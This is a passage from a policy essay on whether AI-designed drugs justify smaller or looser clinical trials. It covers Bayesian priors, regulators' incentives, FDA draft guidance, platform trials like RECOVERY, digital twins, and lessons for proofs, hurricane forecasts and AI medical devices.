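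Overestimating the prior causes a larger error when the test is weak. Suppose a regulator accepts a company's estimate that its drug has an 80% chance of working, when the true chance is 10%. If the drug passes a full trial, the regulator will believe it is 99.3% likely to work, when the correct probability is 80%. If it passes a surrogate test instead, the regulator will believe 92%, when the correct probability is 25%.

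The rule also assumes that the test can detect errors in the reasoning behind the prior. If an AI model wrongly concludes that lowering a certain protein will slow dementia, a trial that measures only levels of the protein will not reveal the mistake.

### How much smaller the trial could be

An ordinary drug that leaves phase 2 and passes one trial has a 97.6% chance of working. A regulator could hold AI-designed drugs to that same level of confidence and let a higher prior supply part of it. The trial could then have a higher false-positive rate, and so fewer patients. For a fixed effect size, the number of patients is proportional to

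(z₁ + z₂)²

where z₁ depends on the false-positive rate and z₂ on the power. At 2.5% and 90% they are 1.96 and 1.28. The next table keeps the power at 90% and starts from the 2,000 patients in the example.

| Prior before the trial | False-positive rate allowed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 2.5% | 2,000 |
| 80% | 9% | 1,300 |
| 90% | 20% | 860 |
| 95% | 42% | 420 |
| 97.6% | No trial needed | 0 |

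With an 80% prior, the trial needs about a third fewer patients. To skip the trial, the company would need a prior of 97.6%, which means its model would have to separate good drugs from bad ones as well as a phase 3 trial does. The company would need 124 correct predictions in a row to show that its model was that reliable, by the cautious method used earlier for a dozen successes.

A reader commenting at Asimov Press imagines an AI that can cure a disease in a fast test system with 99% certainty that the cure will carry over to people. The reader suggests that trials might then take only a couple of years. If the 99% were justified, the regulator would hardly need a trial to show that the drug worked. But demonstrating that figure with 95% confidence would require 299 cures in a row to carry over to people.

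### Rare harms

We can have a high prior that a drug works and still know little about whether it injures one patient in a hundred. If no patient in a group suffers a given harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients.

The accelerated-approval trials that Tibau and colleagues studied had a median size of 130 patients, for which the limit is 2.3%. A quarter of the trials had no more than about 86 patients, for which the limit is 3.4%. At a rate of 2.3%, a drug that 100,000 people take would seriously harm 2,300 of them.

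Patients with advanced cancer and no other treatment may reasonably accept that risk, but healthy people taking a drug to slow ageing should not. Cutting the trial from 2,000 patients to 1,300 matters less because, with half the patients on the drug, the limit rises only from 0.3% to just under 0.5%.

These limits also assume that doctors recognise the harm. They may need a comparison group to notice extra deaths among patients who are already ill, as in CAST.

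A good AI model of toxicity could lower the expected risk. But to show that the model can rule out a harm affecting one patient in 1,000, its developer would have to compare its predictions with records from many thousands of treated people.

### A lower bar attracts weaker drugs

The calculation so far assumes that the drugs' prior is fixed. But companies choose which drugs to submit, and the regulator's evidence standard affects that choice.

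Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, which is worth $25 million on average, so a company that knows its drug is useless would expect to lose money by testing it. If the regulator allows a false-positive rate of 10%, that chance is worth $100 million and the company would expect to profit.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, turned this reasoning into a general rule. To deter companies that know their drugs are useless, the regulator sets the false-positive rate at the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 5% here. Tetenov estimated this ratio at about 15% for an average phase 3 trial. On that estimate, regulators could raise the false-positive rate well above the usual 2.5% before useless drugs became worth submitting.

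But the average doesn't show how profitable the top drugs are. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calculates what a company could expect to gain or lose by submitting a placebo to the FDA. It assumes trial costs of $50 million and uses three simplified versions of the agency's rules.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
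|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter bar | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either may succeed | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved aducanumab after one successful trial and one failure. A drug that slowed ageing could be worth more than any drug sold today, so a loose standard would tempt companies most for ageing drugs.

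In another of their examples, a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones pass it. If approval earns $100 million, companies don't submit their useless drugs, so every approved drug works. If it earns $1 billion, they submit the useless ones too. With 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

A regulator could therefore estimate the prior correctly and then make that estimate wrong by acting on it. Suppose that under a strict standard companies submit 100 AI-designed drugs, of which 80 work. Based on this record, the regulator raises the allowed false-positive rate to 10%, expecting that 97% of the drugs that pass will work. Companies respond by adding 100 useless candidates that they would previously have abandoned. The prior falls to 40%, so only 86% of the drugs that pass work.

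Companies seldom know that a drug is useless. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay also discourage bad submissions. In the $50 million example, a company should run the trial if it gives its drug more than about a 3% chance of working. The current standard therefore keeps out only nearly hopeless candidates, and the harm from lowering it depends on how many of those exist. Bates and colleagues call the supply of abandoned candidates "seemingly infinite".

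AI could enlarge that supply by making new molecules cheaper to produce. This alone would not change the threshold under Tetenov's rule, because the company still has to pay for the trial, but cheaper trials would lower it. If AI cut the cost of a trial from $50 million to $10 million, the false-positive rate needed to deter companies from testing useless drugs would fall from 5% to 1%, and the usual 2.5% would be too loose. So faster, cheaper trials, which AI companies also want, are a reason for a stricter statistical standard.

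An evidence standard can also be too strict. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose the size of their trials and pay to develop the drug. In the model, each market has a critical false-positive rate. Lowering the allowed rate below that point keeps out no additional useless drugs, but it does discourage companies with good drugs that would earn little, such as those for rare diseases. For a cancer drug with lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, the critical rate was between 10% and 20%, far above the rate the current standard allows.

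This argument does support relaxing the evidence standard, but it depends on drugs being expensive to develop. Hossain and colleagues used a typical fixed cost of about $650 million for a cancer drug, or 13% of that revenue. If AI brought the cost down to $150 million, the bottom of their range, it would be 3% of revenue. As AI makes drug development cheaper, this argument justifies less relaxation of the standard.

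Companies could also use AI to suggest many uses for one drug. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the regulator should make each test stricter the less research costs rise with the number of claims tested. If a company pays for a separate trial of each of 20 drugs, the regulator doesn't need to make any correction. If the company could test one drug against 20 diseases for the price of testing it against one, the regulator should divide the false-positive rate it allows for each test by about 20.

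The regulator could instead limit what a company earns while the evidence is weak. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to do this for approvals that widen as results arrive. It measures evidence with a score that, for a useless drug, has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

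With a $50 million trial, the regulator could let the company earn $250 million once the score reached 10 and another $2.5 billion once it reached 100. The maker of a useless drug would earn at most $25 million on average from each payment, or $50 million in all, so it could not expect to profit. Good drugs would usually reach both scores. The FDA does not control drug prices, so American insurers would have to apply the limit through the prices they pay.

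### Setting the bar by the harm of each error

A false-positive rate of 2.5% for every disease is hard to defend. Approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one both harm patients, and the balance of those harms is very different for pancreatic cancer than for mild anaemia.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate the best evidence standard for drugs treating 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They scored each disease's severity from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using national figures on deaths and disability. They used this score as the harm, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment.

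They also counted the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug, and the harm to all patients from waiting while a trial recruits. They assumed a 50% prior. Then they searched for the trial size and false-positive rate that gave the lowest total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
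| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. This implies that the FDA is too conservative for some diseases and too aggressive for others.

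In this analysis, the best trials are still large when the standard of evidence is lower. A conventional trial with 90% power needs 1,345 patients in each group to detect the same modest drug effect. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is about a quarter smaller, and the best one for Alzheimer's is larger. Rejecting a drug that works does so much harm that it is worth enrolling enough patients to make that mistake very rare.

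A strong prior changes the result for the deadliest diseases. With an 80% prior, selling a pancreatic cancer drug at once has an expected harm of 0.014 per patient, which is the 20% chance that it is useless times 0.07. Running the trial first has an expected harm of 0.023 from delay alone. For diabetes, the trial is still worth running, because the trial's total expected harm is about 0.005. This is probably the best quantitative argument for what the company in the example wants, if its drug treats something as deadly as pancreatic cancer and its prior really is 80%.

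But the analysis treats rejecting a working drug as if patients lost a complete cure, which overstates what most drugs do. If a drug removed only a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the loss from rejecting it would fall to 0.07. That is the same as for pneumonia caused by respiratory syncytial virus, which affects a similar number of people and for which Montazerhodjat and Lo found a best rate of 4.5%. With a benefit of that size, the trial would also be worth running first, even at an 80% prior.

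The averages can mislead in the other direction too. Prostate cancer scores low because millions of men live with it for years. A drug for men dying of it should face a much looser threshold than 1.2%.

Bates and colleagues object that the analysis ignores how companies would respond. At a false-positive rate of 27.9%, a $50 million trial deters companies from testing useless drugs only if approval is worth less than about $180 million, and few successful cancer drugs earn so little. A regulator using this standard would need another way to deter them, such as the limits on early earnings.

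### The FDA's draft on Bayesian methods

The FDA has begun to describe how companies could put a prior into the formal analysis of a trial. Bayesian methods combine what researchers knew before a trial with its results, as the odds rule does. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance published in January, lets a company define success as

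Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

where *d* is the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is how sure the regulator wants to be. If the probability of a benefit comes out at 98%, the chance that the drug is ineffective is 2%, and the agency can judge whether that is low enough for the disease. The draft also allows companies to propose a bar that minimises expected harm, much as Montazerhodjat and Lo did.

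Companies have already used priors in this way. Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria, prevents a dangerous bowel infection from returning. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial included results from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

*Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) responds to the common objection that a prior is just an opinion. It says that the FDA treats a prior as information from before the study, and that researchers already use such information when they decide how many patients to enrol. This is a good defence of a prior based on earlier trials, but a weaker one of a prior based on an AI model that has no record of predicting trial results.

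The draft's conditions would make it hard for a company to use such a model's confidence without adjustment. The company must settle the prior before the trial and show that it did not select only favourable evidence. The FDA prefers data on individual patients and results from randomised comparisons. It lists laboratory data and expert opinion among the possible sources, but does not mention AI predictions. It says companies have mostly proposed these priors for children and rare diseases, and it will consider other uses case by case.

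The company would also have to discount evidence that might not apply. If researchers used adult results at full strength in a trial on children, the drug could pass regardless of the children's results. One remedy is a mixture prior, which weights each source by the chance that it applies. Suppose an AI model gives a drug a 95% chance of working, and the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is reliable. Averaging 95% with the usual 53% gives a prior of 74%, which would reduce the trial in the example from 2,000 patients to about 1,500.

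Priors can also count against a drug. The draft suggests that a sceptical prior may be appropriate when several closely related drugs have failed, so that a company needs stronger results than usual. This might apply to many AI-designed drugs for Alzheimer's. A regulator that accepts high priors for promising drugs should be equally willing to use low ones for drugs closely related to past failures.

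### Drugs that work "out of the blue"

If a drug works as well as Amodei expects some to, patients' results can overcome a very low prior.

Suppose 5% of patients with some disease recover within three months without treatment, and a new drug raises this to 50%. A randomised trial with 25 patients in each group would detect the difference about 95% of the time. Typically, 12 patients on the drug and one on placebo would recover. That result is about 1,200 times as likely if the drug works this well as if both groups have the same chance of recovery. It would raise a 10% prior to 99.3%, as two ordinary trials would.

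Some effects are so large that researchers can establish them without randomising. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, compare treated patients' outcomes with what normally happens without treatment. Their rule of thumb is that bias is unlikely to explain the result if the outcome is more than ten times as frequent with treatment and chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. They are most confident when the change comes quickly in an otherwise stable condition.

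Psych Safety's *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* summarises the paper and lists some of its examples. The "mother's kiss", in which a parent blows into a child's mouth to dislodge a bead from the nose, raises the rate of success about 1,000-fold. Laser treatment of port-wine stains, a kind of birthmark, raises it about 80-fold, and an operation for acid reflux about 20-fold.

Ratios like these are impossible for most diseases. If 40% of patients would improve without treatment, even a perfect drug can only multiply the improvement rate by 2.5.

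A very large effect can shorten trials even when the disease progresses slowly. Suppose 2% of patients with osteoporosis break a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture. If six patients on placebo had fractures and none on the drug did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A one-year trial with 1,000 patients would usually be enough, instead of the 10,000 or more who now take part for several years. The trial would not show whether the protection lasted or whether the drug caused rare harms, so the regulator would still want the company to follow patients after approval.

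Existing rules already allow small trials for such large effects, so relaxing the evidence standard would help little in Amodei's best cases. If the company in the example believes its drug is that good, it can randomise 50 patients and find out within months. A looser standard would mainly help drugs with more ordinary effects, and for those the regulator has to rely on the prior.

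## Getting the evidence faster instead of requiring less

A regulator can also keep the same evidence standard and help companies meet it sooner. Much of the time between designing a drug and selling it is spent on applications, trial recruitment and waiting for data to reach the regulator, and little of this strengthens the evidence.

### Why better drugs don't automatically mean faster trials

In an interview in early 2026, Amodei speculated that once AI models design better drugs, clinical trials might take only a year. Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes about as long for a good drug as for a bad one.

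Osteoporosis drugs already have the high success rate that AI companies promise, with 84% of phase 3 trials succeeding, yet investment has mostly stopped because the trials are so large and slow. Relaxing the statistical standard would only partly help. By the method in the previous section, a prior of 84% would cut a trial of 10,000 patients to about 5,900, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures to occur.

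Trials, especially early ones, also produce knowledge that AI models lack about how a drug behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. Teslo describes a loop in which improving the models requires more data from people, which only trials can supply. If regulators waived trials for AI-designed drugs, they would lose some of the data that could improve later drugs.

A model that is nearly certain to be right could make trials unnecessary, as AI companies can argue, but only after many trials had confirmed its accuracy. Teslo's best answer to the companies is that models can't approach such certainty without far more human data. A much more capable AI might get by with lab-grown organs or accurate simulations, but its developer would still need the hundred or more correct predictions in a row calculated earlier.

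Teslo separates success and speed a little too sharply, because a "better" drug can be more likely to work or more effective. A larger effect shortens a trial, as with the imagined drug that prevented every fracture, so Amodei's forecast is plausible for drugs with large effects. It is much less plausible for drugs that are only more likely to have an ordinary effect.

### What delay does to investment

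Long trials also deter companies from developing some drugs at all. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they start testing in people. Each extra year of trials therefore leaves them one year less to sell the drug without competition.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this effect in cancer. It gives the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for the 3-year trial in men whose cancer had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial in men with early cancer.

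Budish and colleagues compared blood cancers with other cancers to test whether trial length was the cause. The FDA had long accepted blood and bone marrow measures as surrogates. In their sample, 92% of its blood cancer approvals were based on surrogates, compared with 53% for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates. (Teslo describes this as 112% more private investment, but the figure is for the number of trials, including publicly funded ones.) Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, the two groups had similar numbers of trials. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attracted more research just because they were easier to treat.

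From this comparison, Budish and colleagues made a "rough back-of-the-envelope" estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. They also estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays, more than ten times the gain that Naci and colleagues credited to early access among Medicare patients. Both figures depend heavily on modelling, but they suggest that more may be lost when drugs are never developed than when they arrive late.

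This is the best argument that a slow system does harm even when it makes no mistakes. Supporters of a lower standard can use it too, since the time saved in blood cancer came from surrogates. But doctors and regulators regarded those surrogates as valid, and investors should welcome a year saved in any other way just as much. Budish and colleagues also discuss two remedies that would not change the evidence required. Congress could start the patent term when a drug goes on sale, or the government could pay for more of the long trials. At the time of their study, the FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six had relied on surrogates or on publicly funded trials.

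### Two pandemic decisions

In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, and many were already prescribing hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. On 28 March the FDA authorised it and the related drug chloroquine for emergency use in hospitals. The law required only a reasonable belief that the drugs "may be effective".

The FDA later described the evidence it had relied on. The drugs acted against the virus in the laboratory. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients claimed that they improved more than an unspecified comparison group. A French study of 20 patients found less virus in those taking hydroxychloroquine, but it did not assign patients to treatment at random.

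On 15 June the agency revoked the authorisation. Its reviewers had concluded that the recommended doses were too low to produce the drug levels that stopped the virus in the laboratory. A small randomised trial had found no effect on how quickly patients cleared the virus, and a large one had found no effect on deaths.

British researchers ran the large trial, RECOVERY, at 176 hospitals. They began recruiting on 19 March, nine days before the FDA's authorisation. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. Hospital staff filled in a single online form when the patient went home or died, or after 28 days. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, but that matters less when the main outcome is death.

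Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported the hydroxychloroquine results, and Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported those for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid.

| | Hydroxychloroquine | Dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment in 2020 | 25 March to 5 June | 19 March to 8 June |
| Patients on the drug | 1,561 | 2,104 |
| Patients on usual care | 3,155 | 4,321 |
| Died within 28 days on the drug | 27.0% | 22.9% |
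| Died within 28 days on usual care | 25.0% | 25.7% |

Hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, but dexamethasone did, especially among patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit and may have done worse. In a trial of only 150 patients, about 17 overall would have died with dexamethasone and 19 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

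Expert opinion had been a poor guide to both drugs. Many treatment guidelines advised against steroids, while several countries' guidelines recommended hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. The FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine on 15 June. The researchers announced the dexamethasone result the next day, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. RECOVERY had found an effective drug in about the same eleven or twelve weeks in which patients were given hydroxychloroquine, which did not work, under the authorisation.

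The FDA's decision was understandable, because doctors knew the drug's side effects, patients were dying, and the authorisation covered only those who could not join a trial. RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack. A quarter of its patients died within four weeks, so results came quickly, and hospitals were full of people who could take part. A dementia trial with the same design would still have to wait years for patients to decline. But researchers studying other diseases could copy RECOVERY's short forms, simple outcome and ready network of hospitals.

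### Shared platform trials

RECOVERY was a platform trial, a standing trial that tests several drugs against a shared control group and can add or drop drugs as it goes. Suppose four companies each need a trial like the one in the example, with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on placebo. Four separate trials would need 8,000 patients, while a platform trial with one shared placebo group would need 5,000. Recruitment also becomes easier, because each patient has a four in five chance of getting a drug instead of one in two.

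The drawback is that every result depends on the same control group. If those patients do unusually badly by chance, all four drugs will look better than they are. RECOVERY reduced this risk by assigning twice as many patients to usual care as to any one drug. Usual care can also change during a long trial, as it did once doctors started giving dexamethasone, so a drug added late has to be compared with control patients recruited at the same time.

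Companies may be reluctant to join a trial that they do not control and that tests their drug alongside a rival's. The FDA has revised its draft guidance on such trials to encourage their use, but a public body may have to set up the platform, as happened in Britain.

### Starting the first trial sooner

In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee with scientific expertise approves them. The company notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial but doesn't repeat the committee's review. Teslo reports that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast as American ones, though that figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

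An American company must get approval from an ethics board and file an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Those 30 days are a small part of the delay, because on average more than a year passes between a company's first meeting with the agency and its final application, according to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing*.

Operation TrialBlazer, the health department's 2026 plan to speed up trials, is meant to shorten that year. In its main pilot, which Mikhail describes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, an outside research institution helps the company prepare its application. The FDA reviews each part as it arrives, usually starting with the laboratory and animal data, and the 30-day clock starts when the last part comes in. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot changes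 what happens before the formal review more than the review itself.

Officials say companies could save 6 to 12 months, partly by no longer submitting manufacturing data that a first trial does not need. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) advises readers to treat the figure as a policy objective until the pilot has results. Mikhail's comparison with China also needs care because it sets an upper limit for American phase 1 trials, which "may take up to two years", against a nine-month figure for Chinese trials that is not an upper limit.

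The main risk of lighter review is that fewer experts check a drug before the first person takes it, so Teslo would keep the FDA's full powers for high-risk products such as new gene therapies. An earlier start also doesn't fix a badly designed trial, as Francisco Beca of the trial-simulation company QuantHealth warns in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026).

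None of this would help the company in the example, which has already finished phase 2. But more early trials would give AI developers the human data that Teslo says they need, without putting any unproven drug on sale. TrialBlazer also includes the FDA's draft guidance on approval after a single pivotal trial, which does change the evidence standard.

### Watching results as they arrive

Companies normally collect, clean and analyse a trial's data before sending it to the FDA. In the agency's two real-time demonstrations, the FDA and the company agree in advance on certain safety signals and endpoints, which the agency sees while the trial is running. The FDA hopes to remove the pause between phases, so that a drug could go through a single continuous trial. Its chief AI officer at the time said this could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug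 Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

*FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (Tobolowsky and Valentine, 2026) lists several problems with real-time trials. Raw data contain errors that cleaning would catch. The FDA may struggle to discuss a signal with a company that is not supposed to know the results yet. And the more often anyone looks at the data, the more likely a useless drug is to look effective by chance.

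Checking a trial's results repeatedly can make approval of a useless drug much more likely. If the FDA checked a trial at five evenly spaced points and approved the drug the first time it cleared the usual bar, a useless drug's chance of approval would rise from 2.5% to about 7%. With twenty checks, it would rise to about 12%. Statisticians can prevent this by setting a stricter bar for early looks. In the RECOVERY trial, an independent committee reviewed the results about every two weeks and shared them only if they were strong enough to change treatment. Real-time monitoring could work the same way, but the FDA would have to set the rules before the trial starts and follow them.

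### Vouchers for a quicker review

A company that develops a drug for certain neglected diseases can earn a voucher for priority review, which shortens the FDA's review by about four months. The company can use the voucher on another drug or sell it. In 2025 the FDA introduced a second kind of voucher, for drugs that serve national priorities, with a target review time of one to two months.

Budish and colleagues suggest using their estimate to predict how companies would respond to vouchers. Saving four months should raise investment in the drugs concerned by roughly 2% to 8%. The gain is modest, but it requires no change in what companies must prove. Reviewers might miss something in their hurry, or neglect drugs without vouchers. A voucher that companies can sell also goes to the drug with the highest expected sales, which may not be the one patients need most.

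### How bias enters a synthetic control arm

The synthetic control arms on Amodei's list use data from outside the trial in place of some or all placebo patients. A newer version uses a "digital twin", a model's prediction of how a particular patient would have fared without the drug. The approach is attractive because the company in the example could drop 1,000 placebo patients and give its drug to everyone who enrolled.

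But people who join trials differ from people in medical records. They may be fitter, live nearer to a good hospital or see their doctors more often. Treatment may also have improved since the records began. A model can adjust for the differences it has data on, but not for the others.

The FDA's review of hydroxychloroquine includes two studies with different results. In a Chinese study, patients on chloroquine cleared the virus in a median of 3 days, compared with 9 days for patients treated earlier without it. That study left out 36 of its 233 treated patients because they had not completed the treatment. In a randomised trial of hydroxychloroquine with 150 patients, the medians were 8 days with the drug and 7 without. The FDA considered the two drugs similar enough to judge together.

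Adding patients does not fix such a bias. Suppose that 30% of the people in a trial would die without treatment, but the model predicts 35% because its records include sicker patients. A useless drug will then seem to save five lives per hundred patients. With 150 patients taking it, the drug has about a one in four chance of passing a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 2.5%. With 1,000, the chance is over 90%, because the larger trial measures the same biased difference more precisely.

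### Using predictions inside a randomised trial

Researchers can use the same predictions safely if they keep a randomised control group. Before the trial starts, the model predicts how each patient would do without the drug. Researchers then randomly assign patients to the drug or the control group and compare how far each group's outcomes differ from the predictions. If the model predicts worse outcomes than patients would have had without the drug, it does so for both groups, and the error cancels out.

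Horby and colleagues did a simple version of this in their dexamethasone analysis. By chance, patients on the drug were 1.1 years older on average, which made the drug look worse than it was. The raw death rates give a ratio of 0.89, but after adjusting for age, they found a death rate ratio of 0.83. They added the adjustment after noticing the imbalance. A company should specify the adjustment beforehand, so that it can't choose whichever result makes its drug look better.

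A digital twin replaces age with a prediction based on many measurements. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as memory, the number of patients a trial needs is roughly

usual number × (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial in the example would need 1,500 patients instead of 2,000. With 0.7 it would need about 1,020. If the model turned out to be worthless, the trial would still need 2,000, and a company that had enrolled fewer would risk missing a real benefit. It would not become more likely to sell a useless drug. The European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind, from the company Unlearn, in 2022.

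Using an AI model's predictions to make a trial smaller is much better than asking a regulator to trust the model. The more accurate the predictions are, the smaller the trial can be, and inaccurate predictions don't bias the result. But a smaller trial reveals less about rare harms, so the company may have to follow more patients after approval.

### What the company in the example could save

Suppose the company's three-year trial takes 6 months to prepare, 18 months to recruit patients and 12 months to follow the last patient. The second column of figures applies if the company joins an existing platform, uses predictions with a correlation of 0.5 and gets a priority review.

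| Step | Ordinary trial | With these tools |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 months | 2 months |
| Recruitment | 18 months | 13.5 months |
| Following the last patient | 12 months | 12 months |
| FDA review | 10 months | 6 months |
| Total | 46 months | 33.5 months |

The company would reach the market about a year sooner under the same standard of proof. If Budish and colleagues are right, saving a year across the industry would also raise research investment.

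The tools can't shorten the third step, the wait for patients to show a benefit. If that takes five years, as it might in a trial of a drug for ageing, the tools save the same year out of a much longer process. Regulators would need a validated surrogate endpoint to save much more time on those drugs. Until they have one, longer patent protection or public funding could at least keep companies from abandoning the field.

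## Applying the lessons to products other than drugs

Other products can be much quicker to check than drugs, because even the fastest drug trial has to wait for patients to show a benefit. Amodei expects AI to speed up energy and materials science as well as medicine, but he works out his proposal only for medicine and says the solutions will differ by field.

When a regulator asks for less evidence in a new field, the risk depends on how cheaply and quickly someone can check the maker's claim, how many people an error affects before anyone notices it, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The table gives rough answers, with an ordinary drug for comparison.

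| Product | Time needed to check a claim | People exposed before an error shows | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Usually minutes or hours | None | Yes |
| Hurricane forecast | Up to about five days | None, if the model first runs alongside older ones | The model can be replaced; a missed evacuation can't |
| Medical software | Days to years | Every patient it assesses | The software can be fixed; a missed cancer may not be treatable |
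| AI prescribing of approved drugs | Days for a doctor's review, months for the patient's health | Hundreds, if use grows in stages | Usually |
| New drug | Months to years | Thousands | Sales can stop; some injuries last |
| Industrial chemical | Days for skin irritation, decades for cancer | Possibly millions | Often not |

### Mathematical proofs

In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the checked version in 24 days. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

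The agents write each step of a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which are the same whoever wrote the proof. A false proof has almost no chance of passing, so the likelihood ratio is enormous and mathematicians don't need a prior about the author.

People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, because a computer can correctly check a proof of something other than the intended theorem. That mistake resembles designing a perfect molecule for the wrong target, but it is much easier to catch because the definitions are far shorter than the proof, and a mathematician can read them before anyone relies on the result.

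A computer check is stricter than the review that human proofs normally get. AI made this check practical for a proof that few people could have read in full, so the standard did not need to be lowered for AI. If a product has a test this reliable and easy to run, better AI is a reason to require the test more often.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The center ranks the model among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to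 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

AI models earned this trust quickly because every storm tests their forecasts. A model issues each forecast before the outcome exists, so the answer can't have been in its training data. Within days, forecasters can measure the error and compare it fairly with older models' errors on the same storm, and nobody can leave the bad forecasts out of the count. Forecasters can also watch a new model for months without acting on its forecasts, so its early mistakes harm nobody.

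Sealed forecasts of other companies' trials, as suggested earlier, would bring drug models closer to this position sooner than the back-testing Hassabis proposes.

Even so, the scores contain less information than the number of forecasts suggests. A model that misjudges a storm on Monday will probably misjudge it again on Tuesday, so a season with 14 storms is closer to 14 tests than to several hundred. A good average is also weak evidence of how well a model predicts the rare storm that strengthens suddenly just before it reaches a city. That is a good reason to keep the older models running and leave the final forecast to people, as the center does.

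### Medical software

US law treats software that reads scans or diagnoses disease as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker generally doesn't have to test it on new patients first. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. About 97% came through this pathway, and only six reported a randomised trial.

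Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effects on patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some, but the share of devices tested on such outcomes would still be small even if they had missed several times as many trials as they found.

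These devices provide some evidence of what happens under a looser standard. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual share for 510(k) devices. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

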